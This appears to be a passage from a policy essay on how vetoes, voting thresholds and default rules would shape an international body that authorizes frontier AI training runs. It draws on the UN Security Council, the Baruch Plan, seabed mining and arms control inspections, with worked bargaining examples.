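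As under consensus, a government with a veto can let through a proposal it doesn't want to endorse. China did this in November 1990 by abstaining when the UN Security Council authorized force against Iraq.

### What the power index leaves out

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the Shapley–Shubik index in their 1954 article, *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. The fifteen members can join a coalition one at a time in 15! possible orders. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival first gives the coalition enough support to pass a proposal. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

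For an elected member to be pivotal, exactly eight members must have joined before it, including all five permanent members. The other three come from the nine remaining elected members, which allows C(9,3) = 84 combinations. The first eight can arrive in 8! orders and the last six in 6! orders, so the elected member's index is

C(9,3) · 8! · 6! / 15! = 0.19%.

The ten elected members therefore have 1.9 percent of the voting power between them. Each of the five permanent members has about 19.6 percent, 105 times as much as an elected member. Before 1966 the Council had six elected members and needed seven votes. The same calculation gives those six a combined 1.3 percent, so adding four seats barely changed the elected members' share.

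The index assumes that all orderings are equally likely, which is unrealistic for rivals. If the United States proposes to authorize an American project, Britain will probably join early and China late, if at all. If China always joins last, it is pivotal in every ordering, and the other fourteen members are never pivotal. The index gives Britain and China the same 19.6 percent because it doesn't depend on their preferences.

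A rival deciding whether to give up sabotage needs to know how often its objection would stop a project, which is the probability b in the earlier model. With a named veto, its objection always produces a refusal, so if the developer state obeys 80 percent of refusals, b is 0.8. That is twice the rival's minimum of 0.4, but it is also above 0.7, the most that the developer state would accept from a rival that objected to everything.

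### The quarrel over the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over vetoes in a scheme to license nuclear projects. They had agreed the previous December that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission to plan international control. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Soviets had a veto there, whereas the General Assembly decided by majority vote, and most of its members were closer to the United States.

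In June 1946, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the commission an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities dangerous to world security (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). It would license and inspect the rest, and running a dangerous project without a license would count as a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

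An earlier American draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, relied on openness and cooperation and included no punishment, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added penalties and insisted that no state should be able to veto them. Under the Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members concurred, so any of the five could block its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said. He also argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

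The dispute involved two vetoes, one over the authority's daily work and the other over punishment. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) includes a Mexican amendment under which great-power unanimity would have no bearing on the daily work, and no government could use a veto to obstruct inspections. On punishment, the treaty would define the crimes and penalties, and no wilful violator could escape those penalties "by veto or otherwise", but the commission's working committee could not agree on that phrase.

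The Soviet Union gave way on inspections. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called it "indisputable" that inspectors should work under their own rules, with majority decisions where appropriate, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* in the New York Herald Tribune. He did not give way on punishment. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko agrees that violators must be punished but argues that the Council should decide on sanctions as the Charter required, with the five powers unanimous. He said that dropping unanimity would mean assuming from the start that the great powers might be the violators. Another delegate replied on February 25, in a debate recorded by the United Nations, that punishment could not then depend on the will of any one permanent member. The reply seems correct, since a rule is of little use if it exempts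 the states most able to break it.

Documents from Stalin's personal archive show the same preference for a body in which the Soviet Union could block decisions. On November 7, Foreign Minister Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, reported that the American press was attacking the Soviet plan for lacking international control, and suggested proposing permanent control and inspection "in the system of the Security Council". Two days later, Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, agreed and added that control over the atomic ban should be permanent. He also approved Molotov's proposal about the veto. He treated the instructions on using it as internal, and wanted speeches to stress that the Soviet Union had never misused it.

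The Soviet Union had good reason to expect to lose votes. The Atomic Energy Commission decided by a majority of its twelve members, so blocking a decision took six, and the Soviet Union could count on only one ally, Poland. On December 30 the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with those two states abstaining. They could have blocked it only if the rule had required at least eleven votes, which is close to unanimity.

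Baruch was asking every great power to give up the same veto protection, but losing it would have left the Soviet Union far more exposed than the United States. Nine other members, including Britain, France and China, voted with the United States.

The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the Council never adopted the plan.

### How much the veto explains

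The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of disarmament as well as the veto, though contemporaries thought the veto was the main obstacle and Kihss called it the only major point of disagreement. On the day of the vote, Gromyko also objected that a ban on atomic weapons should come first, according to the Australian delegation's cable home, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946). The United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban before it accepted the controls. Under any voting rule, either order would have left one side exposed in the meantime.

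It is also unclear whether Stalin wanted an agreement at all. He had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* argues that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, though this doesn't mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides in 1946 that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference.

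American commitment was also doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that several causes would each have been enough to produce the failure. They cite mistrust, conflicting interests around the world and an American administration that by mid-1946 had given up whatever hope it had.

The veto therefore explains why the Soviet Union rejected this text, but probably not why there was no agreement. If Baruch had dropped his demand, Stalin would most likely have found another reason to refuse, or signed and kept his bomb program going, protected by the veto. The evidence is imperfect, since Gromyko's verdict is a recollection and Sobolev may have been speaking loosely. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and if it expected to catch up within a few years, it had little reason to accept controls that would stop it.

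The difference between the two vetoes is the most useful part of the episode for an AI body. A rival can use a veto over authorizations to stop a developer state's project, but the developer state can use a veto over penalties to build what the body has refused and then block its own punishment. If both states hold both vetoes, the penalty veto partly cancels the authorization veto. Suppose the developer state would obey 80 percent of refusals if it expected penalties but only 30 percent if it could veto them. The rival's b falls from 0.8 to 0.3, below the 0.4 it needs, even though the rival can still refuse every project. A rival offered a named veto should therefore ask whether the developer state will have one over penalties.

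Gromyko wanted a veto as protection from penalties. A state that fears another's AI project would mainly want the power to refuse authorization, and it might accept Baruch's position that no state should be able to veto penalties if it had no secret project of its own. The United States and China would each be a developer and a rival, so both would probably ask for vetoes over authorization and penalties.

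### A state that can act without the body

Veto holders also have to consider what happens after a veto. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), the political scientist Erik Voeten models bargaining in the UN Security Council between a superpower that wants action and other veto holders that want less or none. The superpower can also act outside the Council, alone or with allies, though this is more burdensome for it. Without that option, the veto holder most attached to the status quo would set the limit on what the Council could do. Because the superpower can act anyway, a veto holder may approve a resolution it likes less than the status quo to avoid action outside the Council that it likes even less.

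A made-up example applies this to AI. Let 0 stand for no training run and 100 for the full run that the developer state wants. The rival most prefers a small run of 20, and each side's loss is its distance from the outcome it wants. If a veto means no run, the rival accepts anything up to 40, because 40 is as far from 20 as 0 is.

Now suppose the developer state can build a run of 80 outside the body, with an extra loss to itself of 30. A veto would lead to 80, so the rival accepts any authorized run up to 80. Building outside would leave the developer state with a total loss of 50, because the run is 20 short of its ideal of 100 and it bears the extra loss of 30. It therefore insists on an authorized run of at least 50. The two states settle between 50 and 80, a larger run than the rival would have accepted if its veto had been final.

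The threat to build alone has to be credible. If the extra cost of building outside is above 80, the developer state would rather have no run, and the rival's limit goes back to 40. In Voeten's model, bargaining can also fail when the other veto holders are unsure whether the superpower would act alone, because they may hold out thinking it is bluffing when it is not.

In 1990 China abstained in the Security Council, allowing a war it did not support. In 1999 Russia and China opposed the use of force over Kosovo, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia without asking the Council to authorize it. The Council approved an international presence in Kosovo that June, after the bombing had achieved its main aim. Neither case shows what the veto holders would have done if the United States had been unable to act alone, but both roughly fit the model's predictions.

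A veto is therefore worth more to a state that can raise the cost of building outside the body. If the possibility of sabotage raises the developer state's extra cost from 30 to 60, the developer state will accept a run as small as 20. A rival that gave up sabotage completely in exchange for a veto would lower that cost again and weaken its new veto. The weaker promise described earlier, which protects only authorized projects, would suit the rival better and also give the developer state a reason to stay in the body.

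### Who would hold a veto

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mostly avoids this question by starting with a council of two. A larger body would have to decide how many vetoes to grant and to whom. The table assumes fifteen members and nine required votes, and varies only the number of vetoes.

| States with a veto | Shapley–Shubik index of each | Combined index of the other members | Chance of approval if each member consents 90% of the time |
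|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.7% | 26.7% | 81% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 12.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 1.9% | 59% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 0% | 39% |
| 15 (consensus) | 6.7% | – | 21% |

If nine members held vetoes, they would have the nine votes required between them, so the other six members could never change a result. Each veto beyond the second also lowers the chance of approval by several percentage points, which is a good reason to keep the list of veto holders short.

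The vetoes could go to the leading AI developers, currently the United States and China. No authorization scheme could work without them, since they could build outside it. Having only two vetoes would also leave the other members some power. But this criterion excludes states such as Russia, which is well behind in frontier AI but has missiles and skilled hackers, as well as a nuclear deterrent to protect. Russia would keep its threats because the body had offered it nothing to give them up. The criterion would also give every ambitious government a reason to build frontier AI, since doing so would earn a veto, and the list could soon be out of date.

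Nuclear powers are easier to identify. Nine states have nuclear weapons, although Israel doesn't acknowledge its own. They have a strong claim to a veto because superintelligence might neutralize their deterrents, and most of them could plausibly strike a data center somewhere. But nine vetoes, including one for North Korea, would make contested authorizations rare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967. They are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, so using the treaty's definition would recreate the Council's vetoes. Britain and France could then stop an American project that they have no intention of attacking, while India and Israel could not, despite their considerable means of disruption.

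The ability to disrupt a project is the criterion that best fits the purpose of the exchange, because the states most likely to succeed at sabotage are the ones that need a strong vote before they give up their threats. Voeten's argument also supports this criterion, since these states can impose serious consequences on anyone who ignores their refusal. The list would probably include the United States, China and Russia. Israel might qualify for its cyber capabilities, and perhaps the Netherlands, which could withhold the machines that chipmakers need.

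### Rewarding the power to disrupt

The objection that votes based on disruptive capacity reward states for building malware and missiles also applies to vetoes for disruptive states. But under weighted voting, each improvement in a state's arsenal might bring a few more votes, whereas a state either has a veto or doesn't. China would already have a veto and couldn't gain another by improving its malware, and a state with no capable hackers has no realistic hope of getting one. The temptation is strongest, and could be considerable, for states that fall just short of qualifying, perhaps Iran or North Korea.

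A state near the admission threshold would also have to prove its ability to commit sabotage, perhaps by attacking a real data center. The admission rule could then cause sabotage that would not otherwise have happened.

Two considerations weaken the objection. Large states already have strong military reasons to build missiles and cyber weapons, and a seat on an AI council would add little to those reasons. The incentive also depends on whether other states can join the list. The UN Charter named its five permanent members in June 1945, before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon. All five later built one, but so did India, which has wanted a permanent seat for decades and still doesn't have it. Because the Charter names the permanent members and sets no criteria by which another state could qualify, building nuclear weapons does not earn a state a veto in the Security Council.

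An AI treaty could do the same. Negotiators would privately consider which states could wreck a project, and the text would list those states without giving a reason. Once the treaty took effect, states would lose most of their incentive to demonstrate that they could sabotage a project, but during the negotiations a state might still stage a demonstration to get onto the list. A fixed list also becomes outdated. A state that became capable of sabotage ten years later could threaten projects but would have no vote, and the original members would be reluctant to dilute their power by admitting it.

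Denying a veto to a state that can already sabotage AI projects seems more dangerous than encouraging other states to acquire that ability, provided that the list of veto holders is short and closed. The excluded state can attack the first project it fears, whereas a state seeking a veto has to build an arsenal, prove that it works and persuade the existing veto holders to amend the treaty.

### States without a veto

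The remaining states would have a vote but no individual power to block a decision. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Australia and other smaller countries fought to restrict the great-power veto. They mostly failed, because the great powers made clear that without the veto there would be no United Nations. Smaller states would probably face the same choice over an AI body, and a weak vote in a body that can restrain the great powers may still be better than no body.

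Vetoes for named great powers don't protect against a project that all the veto holders want. If the United States and China both wanted a training run that everyone else considered reckless, neither veto would stop it. In a fifteen-member body with two vetoes and a threshold of nine, seven of the other thirteen members would have to vote no or abstain to block it. Raising the threshold to twelve would reduce that to four. That would give the smaller states real protection against a reckless project backed by both powers, but any four of them could also block any other project that both powers had accepted.

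## What happens when the body cannot decide

When a veto or a blocking minority prevents a decision, the default rule determines what happens to the project. When European governments deadlocked over genetically modified crops, the Commission approved the crops anyway, so the opponents gained nothing from their power to block. A rival negotiating its place in an authorizing body should ask what happens after a deadlock before it bargains over the number of votes.

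### Bargaining in the shadow of the default

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal model a party that makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to voters. The voters compare the proposal with what happens if they reject it, and the proposer picks the version it likes best among those that enough voters would accept. Romer and Rosenthal applied the model to Oregon school districts, where a school board proposed a budget and voters could only accept or reject it. If they rejected it, spending fell back to a level fixed by law, which in some districts was too low to keep the schools open. Voters there had good reason to approve a larger budget than they wanted.

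Suppose a ten-member body votes on the size of a training run, where 0 means no run and 100 means the full run that the developer state wants. The members' preferred sizes are 100 (the developer state), 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 35, 30 and 20 (the rival). Only the developer state may write the proposal. A member votes for the proposal if it is at least as close to the member's preferred size as the default is.

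If the default is no run, the member that prefers 40 will accept anything up to 80, because 0 and 80 are equally far from 40. With a threshold of seven votes, that member's vote is decisive, so the developer state proposes 80 and the body approves it. The table shows the resulting run for other thresholds and defaults.

| Votes needed | Default is no run (0) | Default is the present limit (50) | Default is a full run (100) |
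|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| 8 | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| 9 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

When the default is no run, raising the threshold from seven votes to ten halves the run. With either of the other defaults, the threshold makes no difference.

When approval requires seven votes, a default of no run leads to a much larger run than a default of 50 does, even though it sounds like the safest choice for a rival. The members in the middle dislike having no run at all, so they will accept a run far larger than they want. If the default is the present limit of 50, half of the members have no reason to approve any increase. In this example, the rival is better off with a default of no run only when approval requires ten votes, which gives it a veto of its own.

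The right to draft the proposal also matters. Suppose the full run goes ahead unless seven members vote to restrict it, and the rival drafts the restriction. The member that prefers 70 would accept any limit down to 40, since 40 and 100 are equally far from 70. The rival can then cut the run to 40, half of what the developer state could get at the same threshold when it drafted the proposal and the default was no run.

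These results assume that the proposer knows what everyone will accept, and that nobody can amend the proposal or wait for a better one. If members could amend applications, the outcome would probably be closer to the middle.

### Refusal, approval or no change

Many projects have no size to bargain over, so the body must either permit or refuse them. Suppose each of the ten members is equally likely to favor or oppose a project, independently of the others. If authorization takes seven votes, the project goes ahead 17 percent of the time. If it goes ahead unless seven members vote to reject it before a deadline, it does so 83 percent of the time. Raising the threshold for authorization from seven votes to eight has a smaller effect, lowering the chance from 17 percent to 5.

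Approval by default after a deadline would be nearly worthless to a rival. In the earlier example of two hostile camps of four, the rival would need both unaligned members and one member of the developer state's own camp to stop a project, so it would keep its malware as another way to stop one. But this default prevents a government from holding up a project by failing to respond, which makes it sensible for projects that few people fear. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a version of this rule. For activities such as medical technology, the technical body may create a presumption of approval for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

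Keeping the present rules when the body deadlocks favors whoever prefers those rules, even though it seems neutral. A deadlock over a compute limit, for example, helps developers, because better algorithms let them train increasingly capable models under the same limit.

If a new project is refused whenever the body cannot decide, a blocking minority can stop it. A rival needs that power in exchange for giving up its threats, but this default also does the most damage when members deadlock over something unimportant. An authorizing body could make refusal the default for frontier training runs and releases of weights, and approval after a deadline the default for small runs of a familiar kind.

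### Who has to find the votes for an inspection

Two arms control treaties have opposite defaults for on-site inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory at short notice. The inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 votes) vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection proceeds only if at least 30 of the 51 council members approve it within 96 hours.

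Inaction by 11 members is enough for the inspection to go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, while inaction by 22 is enough to prevent it under the test-ban rule. Few governments could study an accusation and instruct their delegates within the 12 hours that the chemical weapons rule allows, so the deadline makes inaction more likely and also helps the accuser.

The right default depends partly on how quickly a violator could hide the evidence. Data center staff could delete files or move a copy of a model's weights within hours, which favors the chemical weapons rule. But a state might demand inspections in order to spy, which is partly why China argued for a high threshold for approving them in the test-ban negotiations.

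The test-ban treaty also changes its default once an inspection is under way. Starting an inspection takes 30 votes. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless 26 members, a majority of the full council, vote to end it. If an AI body treated training runs this way, a run would be hard to start and fairly hard to stop. A rival would want the run to halt at each checkpoint unless the members voted to continue it.

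Experience with either rule is limited. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, despite several serious accusations. An inspection that is hard to block may deter cheating, but governments may also hesitate to request one for fear that the accused state will request one in return.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those in the chemical weapons treaty, but they don't adopt its default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Their draft instead requires its own Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, this would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centers.

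### Seabed mining: 31 contracts and no mining rules

In the International Seabed Authority's council, deadlock has opposite results for different kinds of decisions. The Authority works under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and covers only the ocean floor beyond national waters. Every party to the convention is a member, but the United States never joined. Contractors need the Authority's approval for a "plan of work", so the process is one of the closest existing parallels to authorizing AI projects.

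The Authority's Council elects a 41-member Legal and Technical Commission, which reviews each plan first. A 1994 agreement, reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, requires the Council to approve any plan the commission recommends unless two-thirds of the Council members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

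The Council has 36 members. Three of its chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, leading investors in seabed mining, and major exporters. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth chamber. If everyone votes, rejecting a plan takes 24 votes, including a majority in each chamber. A majority of a four-member chamber is three, so two investor states could save a plan that the other 34 members wanted to reject.

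The commission's recommendation can therefore matter more than the Council's vote. If the commission recommends against a plan, or makes no recommendation, the plan fails unless the Council approves it by its usual majority for matters of substance, which is two-thirds of the votes with no chamber opposed. A committee of experts that can decide by simple majority determines which default applies. If an AI body copied this arrangement, governments would probably fight as hard over seats on the committee as over votes in the council.

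The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) counts 31 contracts in force at the end of January 2026, all for exploration only. Nineteen are for polymetallic nodules, lumps on the seabed that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Eight are for sulphides and four for metal-rich crusts. The default probably helped the applicants, but exploration also does much less damage than mining, and fewer governments object to it.

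Commercial mining needs regulations that the Council can adopt only by consensus, and members have been negotiating them for years. The 1994 agreement has a deadline meant to prevent such delays. Once a member gives notice that a company it sponsors intends to apply for a mining contract, the Council has two years to finish the regulations. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider and provisionally approve an application. The Pacific island state of Nauru gave notice in 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The two years ran out in July 2023 without any regulations. Members disagreed about whether they would have to approve an application, so the deadline gave them little reason to compromise.

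In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for permission to mine under US law. Delegates heard the news just before the last day of a Council meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The Authority's Secretary-General replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The next month, a US executive order directed federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining, including in international waters, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The deadlock gave the company a motive to look elsewhere, but the company also needed a government willing to license it.

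The regulations were still unfinished after the Council's meeting in July 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 46 countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The deadlock benefits them because no mining can take place under the Authority's own rules in the meantime. Other members complain about the delay, and many contractors blame the missing regulations for their spending much less on exploration than planned. The Council adopted a plan for further work and invited written proposals by October 1 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

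At the same meeting, the Council extended the exploration contract of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of The Metals Company, by five years, in a decision published on July 20 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that some Council members criticized the extension, but that the Authority had found the contractor met all the criteria. Many delegations wanted to keep the decision separate from an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, over which two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries had already taken the Authority to an international tribunal. The Metals Company has therefore kept its exclusive exploration rights under the Authority while another of its subsidiaries seeks American permission to mine in the same areas.

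The United States had not granted the permit by early November 2026. In July it told the Council that it had only announced that it had received applications. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the agency in charge, later certified the company's exploration application, and conservation groups sued over the certification on September 30 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision by mid-December on both an exploration license and a commercial recovery permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

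Even if the United States acted outside the Authority, Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag*, customary international law would still require it to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm in advance. Those duties are a much weaker check than a vote that can stop the project.

A developer state could use a similar deadlock in an AI body as an excuse to leave. Going ahead with a training run that the body had formally refused would be open defiance, but if the body had spent years failing to agree on the rules for applications, the state could say that it had waited long enough, and some other members might sympathize.

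### Chips whose rules expire

A written default needs somebody to enforce it. Aarne and Petrie would build their default into AI chips, so that it would take effect automatically if the body deadlocked.

The three-month limit on each set of rules is only an example. The first versions might last a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and the periods could shorten again if AI began to advance faster. The expiry date forces everyone to update. Without it, a state could put off installing tighter rules until the others had done so, and then be the only one still able to break them.

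All the approvers must sign new rules. If they failed to agree and the design had no other safeguard, the chips would lock. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, this fallback is so bad that most approvers would sign almost anything to avoid it, and the one with the least to lose from a shutdown could demand the most. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if that approver could secretly bypass the restrictions on its own chips, because its refusal to sign would then lock everyone's chips except its own.

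With three approvers, letting a majority extend the old rules prevents any one of them from blocking an extension to force concessions, although two could still pressure the third. The safeguard fails if the only approvers are the United States and China, because a majority of two requires both. Either country could then let the chips lock by refusing to extend the rules.

Letting one approver extend the rules alone would solve that problem but bring back the risk of secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which rules they were running, but a state might smuggle some of its chips to a secret site and claim they had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers every signature, so that the approver couldn't sign two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to further research.

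If everything lapsed, the chips could revert to the restrictive baseline described earlier instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights because it would always permit sufficiently small computations. If the baseline were generous enough, the approvers might not need the power to extend old rules, since a deadlock would no longer be a catastrophe.

This would shift bargaining power toward states that do little frontier research. Such a state would lose almost nothing when the rules lapsed, so it could hold out, while a leading developer state would have to stop its most valuable work. A rival would want roughly this kind of blocking power, and the developer state would resist it for the same reason. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such a veto because they think AI development with possibly existential consequences should have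 the consent of all the major stakeholders. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only research chips, and chips serving existing models kept running under the baseline.

### Thirty-day emergency powers

Expiry dates can also limit the damage from a hasty decision. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research without waiting for the Council if delay would create a security risk. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval.

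Thirty days gives the two governments time to examine the evidence, but the default favors the one that wants looser rules, which only has to wait. It may not even need to wait, because its veto over the technical body's decisions has no clear exception for emergencies.

The Council could instead let an emergency restriction stand until both governments voted to lift it. That would protect a worried rival much better. But one official's mistake could then bind both countries for as long as either found it convenient, and a developer state would be unlikely to accept such a rule unless it had great confidence in the Director-General.

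### How limits on AI would end

An agreement to limit AI also needs a default for when its term ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could agree either to extend the limits for two years or to end them.

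Finke does not say what happens if the parties can't agree on either. Since the agreement is supposed to end after five years, the limits would presumably lapse. The state most eager to resume development could then end them by refusing every extension. A cautious state would be in the same position as the rival in the last column of the table, where a full run was the default. It might accept quite weak conditions because it would otherwise get none.

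If the agreement had no end date, the most cautious state would have the advantage. Under treaty law, an agreement with no exit clause generally ends only when all the parties consent, so any one of them could keep the limits in place long after the danger had passed. Finke expects that states with no plausible way out would be more likely to break the agreement. Finke suggests that a designated group of parties could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity on the conditions seemed too unlikely. Choosing that group would raise the same difficulties as choosing who gets a veto.

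A fixed date has drawbacks of its own. AI companies that expected the limits to end could spend the last year preparing a burst of development, and anyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby. The date would also arrive whether or not the risk had fallen.

Some past arms control treaties ended by default and others continued, but continuing by default gives little protection if any one member can end the treaty. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, was set to expire after ten years unless the parties extended it by up to five. They extended it, and it has now expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was set to continue after its minimum term unless a party gave two years' notice. Notice from one party would end the treaty for everyone, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

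Finke would also let a party withdraw alone after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest build of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and Finke wants the members to have time to respond if an outsider starts one. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements in an earlier study. A developer state that had lost a vote might call the refusal an extraordinary event, give notice and start its training run four months later. A default of no project would then delay the state by only those four months, unless the other members could punish its withdrawal or disable its chips.

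## How a veto holder can hold a legitimate project hostage

A member that benefits from a deadlock can demand something from the others in return for ending it. A hostage-taker could accept the project but wants concessions or delay, whereas a sincere objector expects to be worse off if the project goes ahead. Both will vote against the project and say they are worried about safety.

A veto holder can also do harm through neglect, as when the US Congress left the IMF's reform unratified for five years. This differs from hostage-taking because a government with other priorities isn't demanding anything in return for its approval.

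### Testing an objection

One way to test whether a rival's objection is sincere is to address the risk it cites. Suppose the rival objects that the developer state could lose control of a model during training, and the developer state adds monitoring that outside experts consider adequate. A sincere rival should then withdraw the objection or explain what is still missing, while one that is holding the project hostage will look for a new objection.

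Another test is whether the objection disappears after an unrelated concession. If a rival calls a training run intolerably dangerous, then approves the same run a week later after the developer state lifts a tariff, the danger probably wasn't its main reason for objecting.

Both tests are weaker than they look, largely because much of the evidence about frontier AI is secret. A developer state won't want to show a rival its model's weights or the full results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, and a rival won't want to reveal the intelligence behind its fears. Suppose the other members initially think there is a 50 percent chance that an objection is tactical rather than sincere, and the developer state then fixes the stated risk. If a sincere rival would withdraw its objection 80 percent of the time and a tactical one 20 percent of the time, an objection that remains is tactical with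 probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent. But a sincere rival that can't inspect the fix might withdraw only 30 percent of the time. The probability is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53 percent, barely above the initial 50 percent.

Experts disagree about which safety measures work, so a rival can nearly always find a respectable scientist who shares its doubts. The rival can also ask for more evidence, and if that evidence includes details of how the developer trains its models, the request amounts to a demand for technology.

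A demand for unrelated concessions is an unreliable sign of hostage-taking, because a sincere objector may also accept compensation. A state that expects a modest loss from a project can reasonably approve it in return for something worth more. If the state had said the project might kill everyone, its objection would be much harder to believe after such a trade. A government may also have both motives, if its defense ministry fears the project and its trade ministry sees a chance to win concessions.

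A rival state that runs the same kind of training at home, with the same safeguards, has a weak claim that such training is intolerable abroad.

### What a veto holder can ask for

The simplest demand is for a concession in another dispute. China could refuse to approve an American training run until the United States loosens its export controls on chips, and the United States could demand a similar concession before approving a Chinese run. A veto holder loses little by approving a project it finds acceptable, so it can ask for anything that the developer state values less than the project.

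A veto holder could extract a large share of a project's value. In the earlier model, the finished project was worth V to the developer state and building alone was worth 0.3V, so the state would pay up to 0.7V for a rival's approval. The more the state could gain without that approval, the less a veto holder can extract.

The price also depends on when the vote takes place. Suppose a data center costs $60 billion to build and the finished project is worth $100 billion, for a net gain of $40 billion. If the vote comes after construction and the developer state and the veto holder split the $100 billion equally, the developer state gets $50 billion and loses $10 billion overall. If it foresees this, it won't build. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the two sides bargain before construction, they have only the net gain to split, and each gets $20 billion. A developer state therefore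 has a strong reason to want authorization before it builds.

Instead of money, a rival might want technology, such as access to the model or a share of the computing capacity. If the rival breaks its word, the developer state can stop payments spread over several years, but it can't take back knowledge. Sharing technology also narrows the developer state's lead, so the rival will be in a stronger position at the next vote.

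### When delay is the ransom

A rival with a veto may only want to delay the project. Suppose the developer state is six months ahead and has a 90 percent chance of finishing first. A six-month delay would make the race even, raising the rival's chance of finishing first from 10 to 50 percent.

Suppose also that finishing first is worth $500 billion to the developer state but $1 trillion to the rival, which fears that coming second would endanger its nuclear deterrent. The delay is then worth $400 billion to the rival. It costs the developer state $200 billion through a lower chance of finishing first, plus perhaps $50 billion for idle data centers. The developer state would pay at most $250 billion to avoid the delay, and the rival would accept no less than $400 billion, so they cannot agree on a price for the rival's vote.

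This depends on the rival valuing first place more than the developer state does. If both valued it at $500 billion, the rival would accept anything above $200 billion, and the two could make a deal. The example also assumes that the rival keeps working during the delay. If its own frontier runs need authorization, the developer state can block them in return, and the rival can catch up only through work that needs no approval, such as building data centers or improving algorithms.

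A rival that wants delay is especially hard to identify. It wants nothing in exchange for dropping its objection, so it will keep objecting whatever unrelated concessions it is offered, just as a sincere objector might. The best sign is probably a series of new objections, each raised after the developer state has dealt with the last.

### Experiments with a veto player

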